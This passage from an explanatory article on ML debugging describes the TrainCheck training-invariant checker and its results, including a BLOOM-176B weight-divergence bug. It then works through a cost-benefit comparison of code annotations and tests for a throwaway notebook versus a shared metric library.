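2. It proposes rules that fit the record, such as "the update step changes the model's weights".
3. It works out the conditions under which each rule holds.
4. It checks another training program against the rules while that program runs.

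TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 errors, all within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradients found two. One of the 18 had affected BLOOM-176B, a large language model trained on 384 GPUs. Copies of the same weights on different GPUs slowly diverged, and the developers didn't notice for 10 days because the loss looked normal. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck reported the problem in the third step.

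TrainCheck would be less useful for the errors in this field. To save time, it stores a fingerprint of each tensor instead of the values, and it doesn't track ordinary Python numbers. One of the two errors it missed was a miscalculated number of training steps. The running-mean bug also involved an ordinary number, the batch count, so TrainCheck would presumably miss it too. TrainCheck also needs a correct program to infer its rules from, and a new metric has none. If it inferred them from code that uses formula B, it would treat formula B as normal.

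### When annotations pay for themselves

Annotations are worth the effort if

expected errors × share caught × cost per error > annotation time + upkeep

The share caught should include only errors that other checks would have missed. Every input in this example is an assumption, apart from the two minutes per annotation, which come from the experiment with physical units:

| | Throwaway notebook | Shared metric library |
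|---|---|---|
| Expected silent errors | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share caught | 10% | 10% |
| Cost per error | 4 hours | 200 hours |
| **Expected saving** | **12 minutes** | **60 hours** |
| Writing annotations, 2 minutes each | 40 minutes (20) | 5 hours (150) |
| Upkeep and false alarms | 10 minutes | 15 hours |
| **Total cost** | **50 minutes** | **20 hours** |

The 200 hours represent 20 teams each losing 10 hours redoing work with a corrected metric. Annotating the library is so much more worthwhile mainly because each error there wastes many people's time. The library's annotations would save as much time as they take if they caught 3.3% of the errors, which is below both one in nine and one in 20, while the notebook's annotations would have to catch 42%.

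A coding agent could change the result for the notebook. If annotation and upkeep took 10 minutes, including the time to read the agent's annotations, the expected saving of 12 minutes would slightly exceed that. The formula also leaves out crashes. If the notebook crashed on a shape mismatch five times, and a clearer message saved five minutes each time, the saving would rise to 37 minutes. That still wouldn't justify 50 minutes of manual work, but it would justify 10 minutes with an agent.

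For the library, suppose that tests on known answers take 40 hours to write and catch half of the errors. They would save 300 hours, or 7.5 per hour of work, compared with 3 for annotations, so the team should write the tests first. That would leave 1.5 errors. If annotations caught 10% of those, they would save 30 hours, which is still more than the 20 they take to add. They would not be worth adding if they mostly caught errors that the tests had already found.
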